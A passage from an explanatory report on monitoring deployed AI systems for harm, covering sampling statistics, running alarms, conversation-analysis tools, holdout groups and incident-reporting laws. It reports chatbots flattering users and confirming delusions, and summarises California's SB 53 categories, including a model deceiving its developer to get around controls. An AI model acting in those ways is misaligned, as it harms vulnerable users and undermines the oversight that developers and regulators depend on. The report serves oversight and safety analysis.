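Many hospitals still do not make these comparisons. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, and cite a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and others in *Health Affairs*. Checking for bias is harder than checking for accuracy because, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing whether deployed models produce biased results. A hospital has to choose which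 groups and outcomes to compare, and the cost score shows how much that choice can affect the result.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, but its rules leave gaps. Obermeyer notes that a model that uses heart traces counts as a device, while one that uses laboratory results for the same purpose is exempt. He also cites reviews which found that many FDA-authorised AI devices rely on fairly small datasets from a single site, and that their makers provide limited information on how they perform in real use. Obermeyer wants the FDA to concentrate on testing predictions against new and representative data, and would exempt more software from device rules if it met performance and safety standards. Such testing would probably have revealed the faults in the first sepsis model, but it would have revealed those in the cost score only if the regulator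 had insisted on comparing the predictions with patients' health.

The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, but these reports work best when something visibly goes wrong with one patient, such as a pump delivering the wrong dose. No single patient's file could show that the cost score was biased, because the bias appeared only in averages over many patients. A missed case of sepsis is easier to report, but even a good model misses some cases, so a nurse who saw one would have little reason to think the software was faulty. To detect a fault, someone would have to know what share of sepsis cases the model missed, and a database of individual reports does not contain the total number of patients with sepsis.

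## What monitoring would have found these harms sooner

A random sample can show what share of people a system harms, which a database of individual reports cannot. In most of the eight cases, a fairly small sample would have been enough. However, sampling works badly for identifying which users are in danger.

### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose n people try a system and none of them comes to harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

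(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A trial of 10,000 people that finds no harm can't rule out a rate of 0.03%. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in the autumn of 2025, and 0.03% of them is 240,000 people. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million users with no cases of harm, which in practice means measuring after release.

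The rule also works only if a trial would reveal the harm, which is doubtful for delusions that develop over weeks of private conversation.

### Measuring how common a harm is

After release, the operator can sample users at random in each period and compare the shares that show signs of harm. OpenAI, for example, could use its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania as a baseline, and would need a sample large enough to detect a doubling to 0.14%.

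If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of users in each sample, the difference between the sample shares has a variance of:

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n

The usual standard is 5% significance, so that chance alone produces an apparent change one time in 20, and 80% power, so that the test catches a real doubling four times in five. On the normal curve these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the true difference must equal 2.8 of them. Solving for n gives:

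n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For proportions of 0.0007 and 0.0014, the bracketed term is about 0.0021 and the squared difference is 0.00000049. This makes n about 34,000 users per period, or one in every 24,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

This assumes perfect labels. Suppose instead that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it flags 90% of real cases and correctly leaves 99% of other users unflagged. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any company's system. The share of users flagged is then:

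q = 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p)

When p doubles, q rises only from 1.062% to 1.125%, because most flags are false positives in both periods. With these values, the formula gives a sample of about 440,000 users per period. That is still small for a large operator, and software could score the conversations without anyone reading them.

The weakness of this method is that it relies on the classifier's accuracy staying constant. If specificity slipped from 99% to 98.94%, perhaps because of new slang or a popular television series about mental illness, the flagged share would rise by as much as if real cases had doubled. Clinicians can correct for this by reading the flagged conversations and discarding the false positives. The formula then gives a sample of about 37,000 users per period, of whom the classifier would flag roughly 400. Because clinicians disagree with one another, a real study would need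 somewhat more users.

Small rises are much harder to detect. A 10% increase, from 0.07% to 0.077%, would mean another 56,000 people a week, but detecting it would require data from about 2.4 million users per period, even if every label were correct.

### Why the same classifier does badly on individuals

If OpenAI ran this hypothetical classifier on all 800 million users to find the people in trouble, the result would be as follows.

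| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 504,000 | 56,000 | 560,000 |
| Everyone else | 7,994,400 | 791,445,600 | 799,440,000 |
| Total | 8,498,400 | 791,501,600 | 800,000,000 |

The classifier would flag about 8.5 million people, and only about 6% of them would be real cases. So few people are ill that the 1% of healthy people flagged by mistake would far outnumber the 90% of ill people correctly flagged. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, six in ten flagged people would be false positives.

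When an operator compares two periods, false positives occur in both and mostly cancel out, but they don't cancel out when it assesses a single user. A flag with a 6% chance of being right may justify a simple, harmless response, such as a more careful reply or a helpline number. It can't justify sending the police, which is one reason the dispute over referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting is so hard to settle. An operator can therefore support monitoring the whole population and still reasonably hesitate to act on individual users.

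### A running alarm

Comparing two periods works if the operator knows when to look. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, checks continuously. Factories have long used it to notice when a machine goes slightly out of adjustment. Each week the operator updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is this week's count of cases, and k is an allowance set between the normal count and the higher count the operator wants to detect. The running total, S_t, rises when the week's count is above k and falls when it is below k, but never drops below zero. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold, h.

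Suppose an operator checks 10,000 random users a week and normally finds about seven cases. It wants to detect a doubling to 14, so it sets k at 10. In these invented figures, the true rate doubles at the start of week 7.

| Week | Cases found (x) | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 5 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 |
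| 10 | 13 | 12 |

With h at 3, the operator gets a false alarm in week 3 and a correct one in week 8. Raising h to 7 removes the false alarm but delays the correct one to week 9, and raising it to 10 delays it to week 10. No week after the change has a higher count than week 3, so a rule that checked each week separately would have either raised the same false alarm or missed the rise.

The right h depends on the consequences of false and late alarms. A false alarm takes up a few days of staff time, while a late alarm leaves people exposed for longer, so h should be low for a serious harm. But at the normal rate, a count of 14 or more happens by chance about once in 78 weeks, so an operator running 50 such alarms, perhaps one for each language, would see a count like that somewhere every week or two. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

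A weekly count would have been too slow for ChatGPT's April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Common harms need daily or hourly checks, and small samples are enough to detect them.

### Analysing chats in bulk

All this works only if the operator knows what to count. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with its chatbot Claude, can help when the operator doesn't. Anthropic contrasts it with tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which require knowing in advance what to look for. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a language model summarises each chat without personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. A model describes each remaining group, and another model checks the description for private information.

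A group of chats about secret mathematical discoveries could show up this way even if nobody had thought to search for one. Clio can also check an operator's other software. *What LLM Users Want*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the tool found groups of conversations that the company's safety classifier had wrongly flagged or passed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, is the closest example of the monitoring OpenAI lacked in early 2025. It used a small model to discard irrelevant chats and a larger one to rate the rest for their potential to distort a user's view of reality. The potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, which is a share of users rather than conversations.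 In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since people who are harmed may never tell the chatbot.

The researchers also examined a year of conversations that users had rated. Moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users who give ratings may have changed. But continuous monitoring with an alert for such increases could have prompted an investigation in the summer of 2025, months before the study appeared in January 2026. The worrying conversations also received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so the kind of feedback OpenAI relied on in April 2025 can be misleading at another company too.

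Anthropic has let outside researchers use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in the spring of 2026 in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations, seeing only the totals for each category. They were free to publish inconvenient results. The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers, so nobody has yet used this access mainly to look for harm. The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. It also showed that a badly worded question sorts chats into misleading categories, and researchers can't read the chats to check.

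### Measuring the chatbot instead of the user

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft look only at the chatbot's replies, which avoids having to diagnose users. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, such as claiming to be conscious, begging the user to stay and promising to agree with whatever the user decides. A classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then judges them. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the system's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the real instances.

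The system flagged 14.9% of replies in conversations from people who had reported delusional spirals, compared with 1.5% in a sample of ordinary chats. After a chatbot showed one of the behaviours, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again in its next reply. A run of flags could therefore be a useful warning, although a single flag means little.

The researchers could not test whether the system predicts harm, because they had no information on what happened to the users. Role-play can also cause errors, since a character who takes somebody's hand can look like a chatbot claiming to have a body. Still, an operator could have applied a similar measure to each new version of GPT-4o and compared the results, without assessing any user's mental health.

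Chat logs don't show which users later went to hospital, so no chatbot company can, on its own, link data on how people use AI to data on its effects. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop call for governments to make that link.

### Following one user over time

Some harms are visible only across conversations, as in the months of messages that Adam Raine sent to ChatGPT. OpenAI tries to address this with safety notes, which a specially trained model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, so the notes don't seem to make replies much worse.

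Even with an average of 4.34, some notes may be wrong, and a wrong note could carry over into a user's later conversations. These false positives are tolerable while the notes only make the chatbot more careful, but they would become serious if a note led to a call to the police.

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) proposes GAUGE, a method for detecting when a model's replies are steering the user towards despair within a single conversation. It tracks how likely the model is to use words for different emotions, and is meant for cases that ordinary filters miss because no single sentence is explicitly harmful.

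### Staged releases and holdout groups

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users and checks the results before expanding the release. OpenAI did something like this when it A/B tested candidate versions before the April update, but it measured only whether people liked them. Suppose the old version flattered users in 10% of replies and the new one in 15%. By the formula above, about 700 random replies from each version would have been enough to detect the increase, and a language model could have scored them in minutes.

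Detecting slow harms requires a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version for months while everyone else gets the update. If one group then develops more problems than the other, the update is the likely cause, because chance alone decided who got it. This would show how much of the distress among ChatGPT's users the chatbot had caused, which OpenAI's prevalence figures can't show. One per cent of ChatGPT's users would be eight million people, far more than the 34,000 needed to detect a doubling in the rate of problems.

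But a holdout can't reveal a fault that both versions share. OpenAI's chief executive said the version restored after the April update was also too flattering, so comparing it with the update would have understated the problem. The company would have needed to keep some users on an even earlier version.

Holdouts are harder to use on social media because users affect one another. In Myanmar, someone whose feed was in date order would still have met neighbours who had read the rumours in a ranked feed. Facebook could have changed the ranking for whole towns and compared them, though with few towns the result would have been less precise. Meta's three-month experiment around the 2020 US election shows that a platform can run a long comparison when it wants to. An operator also has to be ready to end a holdout early if it has good reason to think one version is harmful.

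### Separate results and random audits

A random sample of 10,000 posts from around the world would include only about 100 in a language that accounts for 1% of posts. Even if none of those 100 were harmful, by the rule derived above, a rate of 3% couldn't be ruled out, so Facebook would have had to sample Burmese posts separately.

Comparing results by group revealed the bias in the hospital score, but such comparisons are misleading if they include only cases that the system selected. A random audit avoids this by checking some cases regardless of their score. In the earlier example of a feedback loop in benefit checks, two groups made the same number of errors, but officials spent all 1,200 checks on one of them. If they had split 400 of those checks equally between the groups and chosen the cases at random, they would have found about ten errors in each group and seen that the model was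 wrong. However, random checks usually find fewer errors than well-targeted ones.

Random audits would have been especially effective against Robodebt. If the Department of Human Services had picked 200 debts calculated by income averaging at random in 2016 and obtained the payslips from employers, as it had the power to do, it would have learned the share of false debts to within about seven percentage points. An operator that scans messages for danger can also have people read a random sample of the messages the scan did not flag, which is the only way to estimate how many dangerous ones it misses.

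### Counting complaints and overturned decisions

Agencies already have complaints and appeals on file, so counting them takes almost no extra work. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals rejected income averaging in roughly four out of five relevant rulings. If a typical debt decision had a 20% chance of losing on appeal (an invented figure), the chance of losing eight or more out of ten would be about one in 13,000. Ten rulings should therefore have been enough to start an investigation.

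The count has to be separate for each method of decision, or appeals against averaged debts will be hard to pick out among thousands of others. It also has to account for how many people the system affects. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which people sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number the chatbot handled badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share handled badly fell from 60% to about 33% even as the number grew, so an operator that tracked only one of these figures would misjudge how the harm was changing.

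The method compares whole periods, so it would miss a harm that rose and fell within a year, as the chatbot flattery of April 2025 did. Complaint counts also leave out people who don't know that a system has harmed them.

### Who receives the alarm

In several of the cases, people such as OpenAI's testers and the Dutch legal adviser Sandra Palmen noticed the problem but could not stop the system. At the monitoring workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

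Before release, an operator should name a person to receive alarms from monitoring. That person should be able to pause or reverse the system without first persuading anyone else, and should not be judged on growth or money recovered. The operator should also write down in advance what result leads to a pause, because it is easy to find reasons to dismiss a bad result once a product is popular. If managers overrule an alarm, they should have to record why and tell somebody outside the team, such as the board or a regulator.

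Pausing a system is often easier than it sounds. OpenAI reversed its April update in about a day, and an agency can stop sending new debt letters while it checks the old ones. For a product that many organisations use, like the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning also has to reach the other customers, because each hospital can switch off only its own copy.

OpenAI's alerts to a user's trusted contact reach someone outside the company, but each alert is about a single user, so the contact can't tell whether the chatbot has become more dangerous for everybody.

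When the people in charge already know of the problem, as they did with Robodebt, an alarm does little unless it also goes to someone independent of them.

### What NIST found missing

The most systematic account of the obstacles is the report by Rao and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026. It draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It collects what practitioners said and does not measure how common each problem is, but several of the gaps it describes correspond closely to the calculations above.

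A continuous alarm needs a normal rate and a threshold, and participants said that monitoring teams lacked agreed ways to set either. Checking a classifier requires correct labels, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. Detecting slow harms requires long-term tracking, which means more logging and a longer wait for results. Splitting results by group requires some knowledge of who the users are. Participants pointed out that it matters whether users are children or doctors, but operators often don't know, and finding out may intrude on privacy.

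Rao and colleagues also found no accepted standard for monitoring deployed systems, and little sharing of results between the companies that build models and those that use them in products. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute for measurement because most people ignore them and the unhappy ones reply, as one participant said.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. OpenAI now estimates how often replies in live traffic fall short of its own rules, and in October 2025 it reported that such replies had become 65% to 80% less common, depending on the subject. It did not publish the rates before and after, so outsiders can't tell how many of these replies remained. Microsoft's and Anthropic's studies show that the methods work on real conversations. Still, none of this is an alarm with a published threshold and a named person who has to respond.

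### Surveillance of users

The most serious objection to monitoring chatbots is that it could harm the users it is meant to protect, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that if a published summary revealed an email address next to a topic such as anxiety medication, somebody could use it for fraud or harassment, and that people who fear such leaks may stop seeking help.

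Removing names and small groups helps protect privacy but doesn't guarantee it. *Clio* (2024) describes several layers of protection, which *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) calls heuristic, meaning they are sensible precautions without a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's.

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee by adding random noise, so that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any particular conversation in the data. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of chats and publishes only keywords that many conversations share. But *Urania*'s guarantee covers each conversation separately, so someone who has had 300 conversations about the same delusion can influence the results 300 times. The heaviest users, who may be the most vulnerable, therefore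 get the weakest protection.

These are good reasons to collect less data, and the calculations suggest that operators can. They could detect a doubling with a sample of tens or hundreds of thousands of users out of 800 million, and people would need to read only a few hundred conversations. Measuring the chatbot's replies is even less intrusive, and Akpinar and colleagues say that nobody should use their flags to judge individual users. The objection is much stronger against following each user over time, which cannot rely on a sample. It seems best to limit that to grave dangers and short periods, as OpenAI says it does. The objection hardly applies to benefit debts and hospital scores, because the agency or hospital already holds the records.

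### Cost, gaming and liability

Participants in NIST's workshops named the cost of monitoring as a barrier, particularly where people have to check the results. Screening replies with a cheap classifier first reduces that cost. In Akpinar and colleagues' sample of ordinary chats, screening cut the number of judgements needed from the expensive model by 97.1%, from about 80,500 if every reply were checked for all eight behaviours to roughly 2,300. Large operators can clearly afford that. A small hospital may have neither the staff nor enough patients for a reliable result, so it makes more sense for the vendor to pool data from all its customers.

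A harder problem is that people game whatever they are measured on. The workshop participants brought up Goodhart's law, which says that a statistic stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If a team's bonuses depended on fewer flags, the team could train the chatbot to avoid phrases that trigger the classifier while leaving the harmful behaviour unchanged. It helps to keep the harm measure out of training and to have people read a random sample of the conversations that the classifier passed. The operator can also change the measure from time to time, but would have to run the old and new measures side by side for a while, because a running alarm needs figures that are comparable from week to week.

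Companies may also prefer not to measure harm, because once they have, lawyers can ask why they did not act. Rao and colleagues list legal exposure among the reasons for keeping data private. The worry is realistic, as OpenAI's case shows. When it published its estimate of users with suicidal thoughts, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, recorded the statement as an incident. In Mengesha and colleagues' analysis, recorded harm rose from two instances in 2024 to at least 10,000 in 2025, and that entry and one other account for nearly all of the increase. Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot, added nothing to the count because Google had published no comparable figure by May 2026.

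Failing to measure harm is legally risky, since a court may ask why a company with hundreds of millions of users never looked for it. But an operator that measures voluntarily looks worse than a competitor that doesn't. Requiring all large operators to measure and report the same harms would remove most of that disadvantage.

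## Incident reporting laws and public incident databases

An incident reporting system collects accounts of harm from many operators, and sometimes from the public. It supplements an operator's own monitoring by pooling events too rare for any one operator to notice and passing them to people who can investigate and act, and who don't depend on the product's success. Several laws now require AI companies to file such reports, but most of these laws cover few systems or have not fully taken effect, so the public record of AI incidents still comes mainly from the news.

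### Two mechanisms from drug safety and aviation

Suppose faulty software causes one recognisable injury per hospital every two years, and 400 hospitals use it. Each injury looks like an isolated accident to the hospital where it happens. A shared reporting system would receive about 200 reports a year if staff reported every case. If they reported only one in ten, it would still receive about 20, which should be enough to raise suspicion.

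Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug. They get around this by comparing drugs with one another, using the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = share of reports about one drug that mention a reaction ÷ share of reports about all other drugs that mention it

If liver damage appears in 3% of the reports about a new drug and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 3. A common rule is to investigate further when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases. A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug caused the damage, partly because people tend to report reactions they have read about. With a shared collection of complaints about chatbots, a regulator could have checked in the spring of 2025 whether delusions made up an unusually large share of the reports about ChatGPT.

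Aviation has a confidential reporting system for people who know of a danger but are afraid to report it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite this system in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to argue for a similar one for AI. The OpenAI employees who worried about sycophancy and the legal adviser at the Dutch benefits office had no comparable channel. The aviation system also collects reports of near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

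### The rules in December 2026

The last column of the table is written as if each rule had applied at the time and place of the harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and companion chatbots are chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations.

| Rule | Who reports what to whom | Deadline | Status | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In force, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Dutch risk model, perhaps the hospital cost score |
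| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Binding | Possibly the ChatGPT cases |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms send risk assessments to the European Commission and a national regulator | Yearly | Binding | Facebook and YouTube recommendations in Europe |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators report crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | Safeguards binding, reports not yet due | The two teenagers, as part of a total |
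| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger | Binding | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents to a state office | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 | None |

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. Canada's bill on chatbots is still before a parliamentary committee.

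### The EU AI Act and its postponement

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the amended text, the provider (usually the developer) can send an incomplete report and finish it later. The provider must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause without first telling the authorities. Once notified of the incident, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

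The deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. That day is R among the five dates, so Article 73 does not shorten the detection lag. The Dutch government took more than seven years to recognise the discrimination in its risk model, and a 15-day deadline would have begun only then.

Article 72 is meant to address the earlier delay. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, but as Mengesha and colleagues note, it does not specify a method. For example, a provider could comply by tracking how accurately the hospital score predicts cost and still miss its bias. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the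 template voluntary and gave the Commission until September 2027 to publish it.

The same regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The start date for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide for companies, explains that the parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone still took effect in August 2026. Article 73 is among them, but the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so for now the duty to report has little or nothing to apply to.

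The EU's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. The Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on reporting, publishing only a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

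Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agency could therefore introduce a benefits model in November 2027 and have no duty to report its harms for almost three years.

The Dutch risk model would probably count as high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain tools that affect access to essential public services. Its discrimination would be a serious incident because it breached fundamental rights. The Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but it might not cover Robodebt, which caused the largest financial harm of the three decision-tool cases. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, whereas Robodebt followed a rule that people had written, dividing a person's income by the number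 of fortnights.

For hospital software that is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and other injuries are reported through the existing system for medical devices. A missed case of sepsis would therefore go through that system, which has the weaknesses already described. The biased cost score might qualify under Article 73 if a public health system used it to decide who got care, but someone would have to notice the bias first.

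Chatbots are not high-risk systems merely because people confide in them, so the relevant reporting rule is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk because of their capabilities. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines, including ten days for a death. If a European teenager died after conversations like Adam Raine's, OpenAI might have to report the death, but it could argue, as it does in the Raine case, that ChatGPT was not the cause. Character.AI's models were probably not large enough for the rule to apply.

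### Risk assessments by large platforms

The Digital Services Act relies on annual risk assessments rather than incident reports. Very large platforms and search engines must assess whether their services, including their recommender systems, create systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public debate, fundamental rights or people's mental health. They must also pay for an independent audit and later publish the results. This approach suits slow harms with no single victim. The assessments should contain evidence like Facebook's 2016 finding about extremist groups in Germany.

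The weakness is that each company chooses what to measure and writes its own assessment. Researchers can use the Act's data access rules to check parts of these assessments. The Act also covers only risks in the EU, so it would not have helped people in Myanmar.

Article 18 of the same Act requires a company that hosts users' content to tell the police promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. This is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI required in June 2025 in the Tumbler Ridge case. It is uncertain whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

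### California and New York

Since January 2026, SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software. People injured by a violation can sue. Character.AI's app clearly fits the law's definition of a companion chatbot, and ChatGPT arguably does.

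From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This number is a poor proxy for harm because it rises when a chatbot gains users or gets better at recognising distress, as well as when more users are in danger. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The yearly total might have included those referrals, but it would not have included the dangerous answers his parents allege.

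SB 53 concerns much larger disasters. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its critical safety incidents are of four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

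SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, so the law would probably not have required a report even if ChatGPT had encouraged the shooter. The last item on the list is still valuable because it requires a company to report a warning sign before anybody is hurt.

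New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires the incident reports to be public. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but not to report any figures.

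### The FTC inquiry and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand information from companies even when no law requires them to report incidents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The FTC had begun a separate inquiry into seven chatbot companies in 2025.

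Subpoenas can compel the company to hand over evidence, including internal messages, so they could reveal more about the ChatGPT cases than any report it would write itself. But an investigation covers only what the agency thinks to ask about, and it creates no continuing duty to report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. OpenAI, Meta and Google operate systems involved in five of the eight cases. It is not yet clear whether their auditors will examine harm to ordinary users.

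### Databases built from the news

Two public databases track AI incidents. Editors of the AI Incident Database collect news stories and public submissions about alleged harms and near misses. According to Abraham and colleagues, it held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports, in October 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan the news.

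An incident usually enters these databases only after somebody has published a story about it. The databases can therefore warn other operators and regulators about a known kind of harm, but they can rarely reveal one that is not yet public. The measured delay from event to report has a mean of 170 days for self-driving vehicles and a median of one day for recent deepfakes. Neither figure includes harms that nobody has reported.

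News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most of the increase was repeated coverage. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

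### The comparison with mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues tested what such a database can show about how a harm develops over time. They defined six phases, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control, much as health agencies do for epidemics. They then assigned each month a phase based on self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, and separately based on the collision reports that California requires within ten days, using the same rules for both.

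The two sources gave the same phase in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%. Because some phases are more common than others, chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month. The sources agreed more often in the other 39 months, a third of the time, but the researchers found that the database's phase still gave essentially no information about California's.

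Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never exceeded 0.2 and was never statistically significant. The database was missing most of the collisions, which is harder to fix than delay.

Human readers did somewhat better. The researchers read the underlying stories and picked out the self-driving company Waymo's arrival in California, the expansion of its rival Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test of what an expert panel could do.

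Their second example, deepfakes, shows why it matters who receives a report. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its tests, and several states investigated. For deepfakes, the researchers estimated the level of risk, taking into account media attention and the availability of the software. The estimate rose in March 2022, about a year before the number of recorded incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Anonymous users had already copied the software thousands of times, so no company could recall it.

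### Separating more harm from more use

A rising count of incidents can mean that a system has become more dangerous or only that more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure, the number of occasions when harm could occur, separately from harm. They call a trend "escalating" if harm per use rises while use holds steady or grows, and "mitigating" if harm per use falls while use grows. The other two categories cover falling use. They say analysts should leave a trend unclassified if the evidence is too poor.

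For chatbots and self-harm, the researchers estimated that harm grew more slowly than exposure between 2024 and 2025, so they classed the trend as mitigating. They then ran simulations that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. The trend was mitigating in 58.6% of simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%.

Even that moderate confidence may be too high. The estimated fall in harm per use is based almost entirely on OpenAI's own scores for its models on difficult conversations, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. If competitors improved less, or if the scores don't reflect ordinary use, chatbots in general may not have become safer. The method is sound, but it needs data that companies mostly don't publish.

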